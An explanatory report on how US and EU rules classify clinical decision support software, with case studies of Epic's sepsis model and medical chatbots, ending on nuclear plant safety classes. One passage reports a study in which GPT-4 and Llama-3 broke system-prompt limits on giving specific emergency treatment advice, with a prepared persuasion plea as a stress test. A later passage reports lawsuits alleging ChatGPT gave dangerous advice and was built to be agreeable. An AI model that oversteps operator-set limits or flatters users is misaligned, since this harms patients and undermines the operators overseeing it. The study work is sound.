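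The FDA's definition of a health care professional covers reviewers with very different training, including physicians, pharmacists, practical nurses and technologists. A maker has to specify which of them its software is for and write the explanation to suit them, but a hospital may later give the tool to staff with less training than the maker expected.

More disclosure can hinder review, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient can't read a complete account of a complicated algorithm and may read less when given more. In its revised guidance, the FDA therefore asks makers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, welcome the change, partly because the earlier disclosure requirements seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets. A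 summary is easier to read, but it gives the doctor less to check the recommendation against.

The test is harder to apply to AI products. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might describe, but as the law firm Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it does not explain how products such as medical chatbots for doctors could meet the criteria. A language model can give references and a fluent rationale with every answer. A doctor can check the references, but the rationale may not describe how the model reached the answer.

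### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's first final guidance on these criteria, issued in September 2022, exempted considerably less software than the agency's 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance with a looser version, which Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not invite public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size.

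The biggest change concerns tools that give a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA held that software offering one specific diagnosis or treatment failed the third criterion, because it directed doctors instead of supporting them. To stay exempt, software had to present a list of options. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that a user who sees one answer is "more likely to accept a single output as correct" without considering other information. In 2026 the agency still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules for devices.

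Risk scores have also become easier to sell. The 2022 guidance treated any score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, which made the software a device. The 2026 version drops that statement and gives examples of scores that the FDA does not intend to regulate. One predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another predicts the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. If the heart score predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the software remains a regulated device. The FDA does not specify where the cutoff is between 24 hours and 90 days.

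Software for urgent decisions is still a device under the FDA's 2026 guidance, but for a different reason. In 2022 the FDA listed time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains no such condition. The FDA now relies on the fourth criterion instead, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

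On 29 January the FDA issued a corrected version, which formally supersedes the one from 6 January. The FDA describes the change as a minor correction on two pages, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update. This was presumably the reference that Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed on 8 January still remained under the third criterion. The correction did not change the policy, and it missed several examples at the end of the document that still describe urgent tools as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

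The discussion of automation bias also moved from the third criterion to the fourth, and the FDA still considers both automation and urgency when it decides whether a doctor can review a recommendation independently. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), is therefore only half right to treat the removal from the third criterion as a retreat that lets doctors use more software without device rules. The FDA dropped entirely the argument that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. That argument was the main reason for the rule that the FDA relaxed, and the revised guidance cites no new evidence against it.

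Another law firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that even the surviving passage has little support, because the FDA still cites only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, before smartphones were widespread. The criticism of the citation is fair, but automation bias itself has much better support, including the mammogram experiment described earlier. The FDA could have cited a good deal of medical research, some of which would have supported the stricter rule of 2022.

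### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

*Enforcement discretion* means that a regulator chooses not to apply rules that legally cover a product. A tool that recommends one treatment is still a device under the FDA's reading of the statute, but its maker can sell it without FDA clearance as long as the policy lasts. Gonzalez and Newberger were puzzled that the agency didn't reinterpret the third criterion instead, since the result for developers is the same. They noted that enforcement discretion lets the FDA withdraw its leniency if it needs to. The guidance does not bind the agency in any case.

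This flexibility could be useful if single-recommendation tools turn out to cause harm. But the FDA would first have to hear about the harm, and it is less likely to be watching a product it has decided to leave alone.

The condition that only one option be "clinically appropriate" is also hard to apply. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't told developers how to judge this, so they will initially have to decide for themselves. In one of the FDA's examples, the software may show several possible diagnoses for some patients and only one for others, when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software then determines whether the doctor sees any alternatives. If it wrongly rules out the correct diagnosis, the doctor gets a single wrong answer in the format that the FDA used to consider most likely to mislead.

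On 7 January 2026, the day after the looser guidance appeared, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*, which covered how makers should show that medical software works in clinical use. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, thought the withdrawal seemed to fit the recent relaxation of digital health rules. The withdrawal did not change which software counts as a device, but it left makers of regulated software with less advice about evidence. The FDA seems to have acted in some haste, because the corrected guidance of 29 January still lists the withdrawn document among the existing policies the agency intends to be consistent with.

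### The case for a looser line

Much of the criticism of the 2022 guidance was legal. Brad Thompson, a lawyer who specialises in FDA regulation, argued that the restriction on time-critical tools was one of several that went beyond the statute. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports his complaint that these limits severely restricted both developers and the doctors who use their products. The hospital federation FAH (2020) had raised similar objections to an earlier draft, warning that the benefits of decision support could be "lost to the burdens of over-regulation", against the intent of Congress.

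Others argued that requiring a list of options made products worse. The law firm Frier Levitt describes the criticism that the FDA was forcing developers to build "artificial choice" into tools even where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. The criticism is strong because a list padded with inferior drugs gives doctors more to read and might lead them to pick one of those drugs. The list might not reduce automation bias much either, since a doctor inclined to defer to the software can take the first item.

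Supporters also expect patients to get useful tools sooner. Sheppard Mullin expects the changes to help companies launch products faster and at lower cost, and quotes Makary's remark that regulation needs to move "at Silicon Valley speed". In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), however, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction", whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access to beneficial tools or discourage investment.

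These arguments treat the doctor as the person responsible. Cooley points out that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice. They already rely on textbooks, colleagues' opinions and lectures they only partly remember, none of which the FDA clears in advance. On this view, a doctor competent to choose a drug unaided is also competent to reject a bad suggestion, and withholding the suggestion protects nobody.

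### The case against

The FDA made the best-known argument for the stricter approach in 2022. It argued that a professional who gets a specific answer may accept it even when it is wrong, and may be less likely to look for more information. On that reasoning, a doctor's freedom to disagree is not enough of a safeguard, because the software affects how hard the doctor looks for a reason to disagree. Decision support differs from a textbook in this respect because it can name a drug for a particular patient.

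Gonzalez and Newberger raise a related doubt about the 2026 version, questioning whether the FDA has "to some extent, prioritized innovation over patient safety". They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Much of their commentary is favourable, and they agree that the agency has at times been too conservative about low-risk software. Their warning deserves some weight because they are lawyers whose clients stand to gain from looser rules.

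The dispute is partly about what keeps patients safe. If doctors really review each recommendation, they will catch many of a mediocre tool's errors, and exempting it may be reasonable. If they mostly defer, patients could still be better off, provided the tool is more accurate than the doctors. But patients' safety would then depend on the tool's accuracy, which the FDA doesn't check when a tool is exempt. It is therefore inconsistent to argue both that doctors remain responsible and that software will save them the effort of thinking a case through.

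Neither side has shown how often doctors review the basis of recommendations from exempt tools in ordinary practice. The experiments on deference give good reason for doubt, though most planted errors at unrealistic rates. A maker could settle the question for its own product by recording how often users open the supporting evidence and testing whether they catch deliberate mistakes, but the guidance does not call for either.

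Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, takes a middle position. He wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. A hospital that builds its own model can at least observe how its staff use it, which an outside vendor often can't.

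The FDA is considering another approach for generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, which outlines a way to rate the risk of such devices on two scales. One scale covers what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and the other covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The second is more relevant to whether a tool has a safety-critical role, because it considers what happens if people rely on the tool. The FDA also asks about monitoring devices after they go on sale.

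These are still only questions for discussion. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper isn't guidance and does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority for what it suggests. New rules on monitoring in particular might need new powers. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year that began in October. The Chamber supports the two scales but wants the FDA to apply them only to software that meets the statutory definition of a device. If the agency agrees, it will not rate the consequences of relying on an exempt tool, because the four criteria exclude that tool from the definition.

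### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Makers assess most class I products themselves. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices.

Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information people use to decide on diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Most other software that counts as a device is in class I, apart from programs that monitor bodily processes.

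The maker's stated purpose matters in Europe too, so a company can still influence its product's class by describing the product modestly. But a doctor's ability to review the reasoning does not exempt decision support from the regulation or lower its class. Software that only informs a decision still needs an outside assessment, on the assumption that information can do harm through the person who acts on it.

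The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM), a body of specialists who use radioactive substances to diagnose and treat patients, supports strong regulation. But EANM (2026) reports concerns that certification is "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive", particularly for software and for devices that hospitals develop in-house, and that this may delay patients' access to new tools. For example, a hospital department that writes a useful dose calculator may lack the staff to get it certified. Patients then miss out on its benefits, and incident reports don't record that loss.

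The EU may soon loosen its rules. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification rules for certain devices and abolishing the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Trevino wrote in September 2026 that there was still time to influence it that autumn. For decision support, it matters most whether the final text of Rule 11 moves some products down to class I, where most makers would no longer need a notified body.

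In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, welcomes progress on the reform but warns that the member states' version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has an obvious interest in keeping them, as manufacturers do in dropping them.

### One antibiotic under three rules

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA gives the example of a tool that recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The tool meets the first two criteria because it processes no images or signals and works from ordinary medical information. It would also meet the fourth if its maker explained the tool's reasoning well enough.

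Under the 2022 guidance, the tool was a regulated device because it named a specific treatment. The maker could have avoided regulation by keeping the same algorithm and displaying the same drug at the top of a ranked list of three. When that drug is the wrong choice, the two versions are equally dangerous if the doctor always takes the first suggestion, though the list might prompt a doctor who considers the alternatives to think again.

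Under the 2026 guidance, the tool is still a device because it gives a single recommendation, but the FDA does not intend to regulate it if only one antibiotic is clinically appropriate. The example doesn't explain why no other drug would suit the patient. Doctors can often treat an infection with any of several antibiotics, and a maker might reasonably wonder whether the FDA would regulate its product in those cases. The answer is clearer if the tool also analyses spectroscopy readings to diagnose the infection, because the FDA would then regulate it.

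In the EU, the tool would be at least class IIa, whether it displayed one drug or three. It might stay in class IIa if it were used only for minor infections. For pneumonia in frail hospital patients, where the wrong drug could lead to serious deterioration or death, a literal reading of Rule 11 points to class IIb or III. A notified body would examine the maker's evidence before the tool went on sale, even if the screen clearly explained the recommendation.

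Suppose an American hospital buys the tool for routine infections, and a doctor in its emergency department then uses it for a patient with suspected sepsis, who needs an antibiotic within the hour. If the maker had intended the tool for this use, the FDA would have considered the decision time-critical and regulated the software. But the maker sold it for decisions that aren't urgent, and its classification depends on that intention, so the classification would normally stay the same. If the emergency department makes a habit of using it this way, the tool will have taken on a safety-critical role. A European maker might not foresee this habit either, but it would at least have a legal duty to monitor how its product performs after sale.

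## How have clinical tools outside device review performed in use?

Epic Systems' software for predicting sepsis, the best-studied of these tools, performed badly at first. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, and outside researchers then found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Epic has since released a better version, and trials of other sepsis alerts suggest that they shorten the wait for antibiotics. Many doctors and patients now consult chatbots about treatment. Researchers have counted these questions and graded the chatbots' answers, but they have seldom tracked what happened to the patients.

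### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's extreme reaction to an infection. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are hard to recognise, so hospitals want software that detects them.

Epic was well placed to supply a sepsis alarm because 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used its patient records software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weighs facts from a patient's record to calculate a risk score, which it does every 15 minutes. Hospitals could show its alerts on screens that staff already used. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking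 debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* quotes the Michigan researchers, who attributed the spread of such algorithms to this ease of integration and to "loose federal regulations". The FDA now considers such an alarm a device, but it issued its first final guidance only in 2022, when the model was already widespread.

Some choices in development probably made the model look better than it was. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor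 had already begun treatment. Such an alert relies partly on the doctor's own judgement, so it is not an independent check on the doctor.

### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommends, its model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%).

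Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team got 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use, and disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

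Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients whom the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation. This is a rare real-world estimate of c, the share of a tool's misses that people catch. The remaining 680 or so patients had neither an alert nor timely treatment. Epic called the study's set-up hypothetical, so the doctors were apparently working without these alerts, and the 60% reflects a check independent of the model. If doctors who had learned to trust the alerts caught only 40% of the misses, the number of patients with neither an alert nor timely treatment would rise to about 1,025.

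The model could also have helped some patients. It flagged 183 people with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, about a fifth of all the patients whose treatment was late. For each of these 183 patients, the model flagged roughly 38 hospital stays in total.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic emphasized those 183 patients in its reply and said the model was meant to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss. Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the area under the curve of 0.63, because that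 measure takes every possible threshold into account. Epic had a better argument about definitions, and Singh accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis.

The Michigan study measured the model's accuracy but did not test whether any patient died or deteriorated because a hospital relied on the scores. Its inference that so many alerts would tire staff is plausible, but the study did not measure that either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the original model found areas under the curve ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital would have to run its own test to know where in that range it fell.

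### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and it no longer relies on the definitions that critics had faulted. Each hospital can tune it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

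A study tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, which ran silently in the background. This is a substantial improvement, but all four systems had tuned the new version first, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning.

Most alerts are still false. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would respond to 21 to 35 of them for each case they found that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected.

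The absence of an alert can also falsely reassure a nurse when the model has not produced a score. The model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began in that period. The researchers left those cases out of the accuracy figures, as Epic recommends.

All four health systems had used the original model for live alerts until they switched, even Michigan, whose own researchers had published the poor results in 2021. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently and compared them, but they could not because "study sites were dependent on these models for clinical care". This closely fits role drift, since the hospitals had installed the model as an aid to doctors' judgement and a few years later could not turn it off for a test.

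This dependence also weakens the evidence, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. The study may therefore have counted some alerts as correct partly because of orders they prompted. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. The researchers did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

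### A sepsis tool that the FDA reviewed

Prenosis, an American company, submitted its sepsis software, Sepsis ImmunoScore, to the FDA in May 2023, and the FDA (2024) authorised it eleven months later. The software uses up to 22 facts from a patient's record to assign the patient to one of four risk categories. Doctors are supposed to use it only when they already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.

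The sepsis prediction software scored an area under the curve of 0.81, above the required minimum of 0.75, according to review data republished by Innolitics, a consultancy. About 3% of patients in the lowest risk category had sepsis, compared with 70% in the highest. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, reports that in external validation none of the patients in the lowest category died in hospital, compared with 18.2% of those in the highest.

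These figures do not show that review produced a more accurate tool. Epic's second version has a higher area under the curve than ImmunoScore, but the comparison is unfair to ImmunoScore, which was tested on patients already suspected of having sepsis. Identifying sepsis in that group is usually harder than identifying it among all hospital patients.

The review mostly added knowledge about the software and obligations for its maker. Prenosis had to test the software on patients whose data it had not used in development, and to break down the results by study site and demographic group. It also had to justify its definition of sepsis on clinical grounds, the point on which the Michigan team faulted Epic. A similar requirement in 2018 might have exposed the problem before hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's model.

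The FDA also listed "overreliance on the device" among the risks. To reduce this risk, the agency requires a study showing that the intended users can use the software safely and interpret its results correctly. The label must also warn them not to rely on the score alone. The company must keep checking the software's accuracy after sale and have a procedure for telling users how well it currently performs. But the order does not require anyone to measure how often doctors correct the software's mistakes in ordinary work.

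FDA authorisation does not usually mean that a tool has improved anyone's health either. Of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list, researchers found only three that had been tested for effects on patients' health, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*. Most patients treated with the help of reviewed AI are therefore also relying on evidence about accuracy.

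### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

Some sepsis alerts have better evidence. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For about half of them, the hospital's records system displayed a warning flag and notified a pharmacist. These patients waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5.

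A second randomised trial, in a Thai hospital, found that alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, so a hospital that already treats sepsis quickly may have less to gain. Two further, non-randomised studies in the review also reported effects on mortality.

The evidence that Epic's own model reduces deaths is weaker. In its dispute with the Michigan team, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. In a single-centre before-and-after study published in 2023, mortality among patients who had a raised score and had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the model was introduced. But hospitals often retrain staff and revise procedures when they install a sepsis model, and a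 before-and-after study cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of those changes.

In the first randomised trial, the benefit also came from combining software with staff, since the software brought a pharmacist into the doctor's decision. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a hospital that installs an alert and then cuts back on the nurses who used to look for sepsis. A much more accurate model may do harm there, even though an inaccurate one can help where it brings another person into the decision.

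### Chatbots told to stay outside device law

Chatbots are harder to evaluate than a sepsis model, which does one job, because they will answer almost any medical question. Their legal status depends largely on their makers saying that they are not for medical use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep two language models within the FDA's criteria for exempt software.

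The researchers used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. In the opening prompt, they told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation, so it must support the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and must not give specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in emergencies. They then asked for advice on preventive care, and then on an emergency such as a stroke, a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They ran five scenarios five times each.

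Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the rules, but in the emergencies GPT-4 broke them in every answer and Llama-3 in 52%. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the prompt did not change the overall rates. The researchers had also prepared a plea from a desperate intern to talk the models out of their instructions, but a plain request was usually enough.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That seems generous, since their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat. But much of the advice was sound, including calling an ambulance and giving naloxone, the standard antidote. The study shows that the models crossed a legal line, but not that they endangered anyone. A model that followed its instructions and left out naloxone could have been more dangerous.

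Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. The FDA has also relaxed its guidance since the test, though not for urgent decisions. In an interview for Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman questioned whether the FDA has good evidence for assuming that clinicians can't review advice in an emergency. He suggested that regulators could authorise chatbots for "generalized" decision support instead of one use at a time, but doubted that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a wide range of uses.

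Chatbots' answers to medical questions have become less likely to include a disclaimer about the chatbot's limits. According to the research firm EMARKETER, a study found disclaimers in 26% of answers in 2022 and only 1% in 2025.

### How doctors use them

In a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors in early 2026, 81% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. That figure includes doctors who use it for note-taking and other paperwork. Fierce Healthcare reports that 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from the previous survey. By November, more than half of doctors in another survey used AI daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a shift from administrative tasks towards clinical decisions.

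The most detailed figures are for OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the service's monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent it about 270 million questions, 51.9% of them about clinical decisions. Unlike Epic's model, which spread because hospitals switched it on, OpenEvidence spread largely because individual clinicians chose it, so hospitals are less able to know who depends on it.

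Clinicians often use the service where they are least able to spot an error. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the share of questions about someone else's field ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. The emergency medicine figure is partly to be expected, because emergency doctors see every kind of illness. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the service most relative to their numbers. The experiments on deference described earlier suggest that less experienced people, and people working outside their specialty, are more likely to accept a wrong answer.

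Wrong answers may be rare. In September 2026 an OpenEvidence model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a standard test of medical questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). But an exam question comes with the relevant facts already selected, while a doctor has to decide what to tell the software about a patient. If one answer in a thousand were wrong in practice, roughly 140 million questions about clinical decisions would produce about 140,000 wrong answers, and the number that reached patients would depend on how many of them clinicians caught.

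The same scale could also lead to many better decisions, for example when a small-town doctor looks up an unfamiliar drug. The study of OpenEvidence can't show which effect is larger, because it describes use rather than results and three of its authors work for the company. Anupam Jena, its corresponding author, says information on how such tools affect patients is still limited. The chatbot trials described earlier mostly graded doctors' answers to written cases.

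In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering a version that works inside any electronic health record system, with no licence or integration fees, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). The same convenience helped Epic's sepsis model spread before anyone outside the company had tested it.

### Patients and the courts

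Consumer products give patients answers that no professional has reviewed. These products don't qualify for the decision support exemption, so their makers have to keep them outside device law in some other way, usually by not claiming that they diagnose or treat disease. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in 2026. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that it is an unregulated medical device because its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care. They want the FDA to intervene. Their argument is legal, and they do not measure how users have fared.

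On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also argue that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it. Florida had sued in June. In July, a private lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice had nearly killed a Florida man and accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

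OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them with outside experts, though no system can be perfect. It also called for industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In its published statements, OpenAI focuses on young users and does not answer the medical allegations in detail.

If the courts confirm these accounts, we will know that particular people were harmed, but not how often this happens or how many others the chatbot sent to a doctor in time. Consumer protection law does not require that comparison, because it mainly covers whether a company misled its customers. OpenAI could lose without proof that ChatGPT's advice is worse than what patients would otherwise have found, and it could win even if some of the advice was dangerous.

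## How do nuclear plants decide what is safety-related?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies its strictest quality rules to safety-related equipment, which a plant relies on to survive a specified set of accidents. All other equipment is non-safety.

Some equipment that the test classifies as non-safety can start an accident or make one worse, while some that it classifies as safety-related hardly affects the risk. The NRC has added rules that correct for both errors, but those rules depend on engineers knowing how one piece of equipment can affect another.

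### The definition

The U.S. regulation *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (10 CFR 50.2) defines safety-related structures, systems and components as those a plant relies on "to remain functional during and following design basis events" so that it can keep the coolant in, shut the reactor down or limit a release of radiation. The last purpose counts only for accidents that could expose people outside the plant to doses comparable to limits set in the regulations.

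*Design basis events* are the accidents and disturbances that designers must show the plant can withstand. Choosing them involves some judgement about probability. For example, NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) explains that the list leaves out a rupture of the reactor vessel because regulators consider it too improbable.

Safety-related equipment must meet the 18 quality assurance criteria in Appendix B to Part 50. *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* (Lochbaum, 2014) describes two of them. Criterion XI requires initial and periodic tests to show that equipment can do its safety job, and Criterion XVI requires plants to find and correct faults promptly. Other rules cover earthquakes, heat and radiation. The NRC wrote many of these requirements because a plant often can't test a pump or a cable under real accident conditions,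 so it needs indirect evidence, such as records of how the part was made.

Appendix B, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also covers "all activities affecting the safety-related functions" of equipment, including buying, storing, testing and repairing it. Correcting a fault in a safety-related pump is therefore a regulated activity, even if the software that sorts the fault reports is not safety-related. Some of this software now uses AI.

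The definition has no middle category, so a pump that would cool the core in most accidents gets the same label as a small valve that would matter in almost none of them.

### Non-safety equipment and the Maintenance Rule

The NRC adopted the Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65) in July 1991, after concluding that proper maintenance was essential to safety, according to NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Requires Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plant Maintenance Programs* (1991). It took effect five years later. Besides safety-related equipment, it covers non-safety equipment that meets any of these conditions:

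- operators rely on it to limit an accident or disturbance, or use it in emergency procedures;
- its failure could prevent safety-related equipment from working;
- its failure could trip the reactor, meaning shut it down suddenly, or set off a safety system.

A non-safety water pipe meets the second condition if a leak could flood a room of emergency pumps. The main pumps that feed water to the steam system meet the third because the reactor usually trips when they stop. A trip is a safe response, but other equipment then has to work, so NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness* lists minimizing trips among the rule's aims.

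Plants must monitor whether this equipment performs well enough or show that their preventive maintenance works. They don't have to apply all of Appendix B to it, and it remains classified as non-safety. The licence renewal rule, in the eCFR's *Scope*, also covers non-safety equipment whose failure could prevent a safety function from being carried out.

Before maintenance, plants must also assess how taking equipment out of service will affect risk. For instance, it may be safe to repair either of two pumps, but not both at once. Under the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), inspectors check at least ten of these assessments a year at most sites with one reactor. They also walk through the plant to see whether the work has created new hazards, such as a blocked sprinkler or an open fire barrier.

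Plants can have a financial reason to rely on non-safety equipment. The NRC opened a generic issue, its term for a safety question that affects many plants, about boiling water reactors whose safety analyses relied on equipment not classed as essential to safety. These reactors must keep a margin between the fuel's actual power and the power at which cooling would start to deteriorate. If the analysis shows that a disturbance would use up less of that margin, the plant may be able to produce more electricity. The plant can therefore benefit from relying on equipment that limits the disturbance, even if that equipment is classed as non-safety.

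### Four classes instead of two

In 2004 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.69, which lets plants sort equipment by how much it affects risk as well as by whether it is classified as safety-related. The main tool for this is a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA). Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs and how likely the plant's defences are to fail, and combine the results into an expected frequency of core damage.

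Combining the old label (safety-related or not) with safety significance (high or low) gives four risk-informed safety classes (RISC). Each plant does its own sorting, so the examples here are only typical.

| Class | Old label | Effect on safety | Example | Treatment under 50.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | Significant | Pump that injects emergency cooling water | Existing requirements stay |
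| RISC-2 | Non-safety | Significant | Extra diesel generator for a total loss of power | Existing requirements stay; plant must monitor it and report loss of its important functions |
| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | Small drain valve in a safety system | Many special requirements go, but it must still be able to do its job |
| RISC-4 | Non-safety | Low | Heating in an office building | No new requirements |

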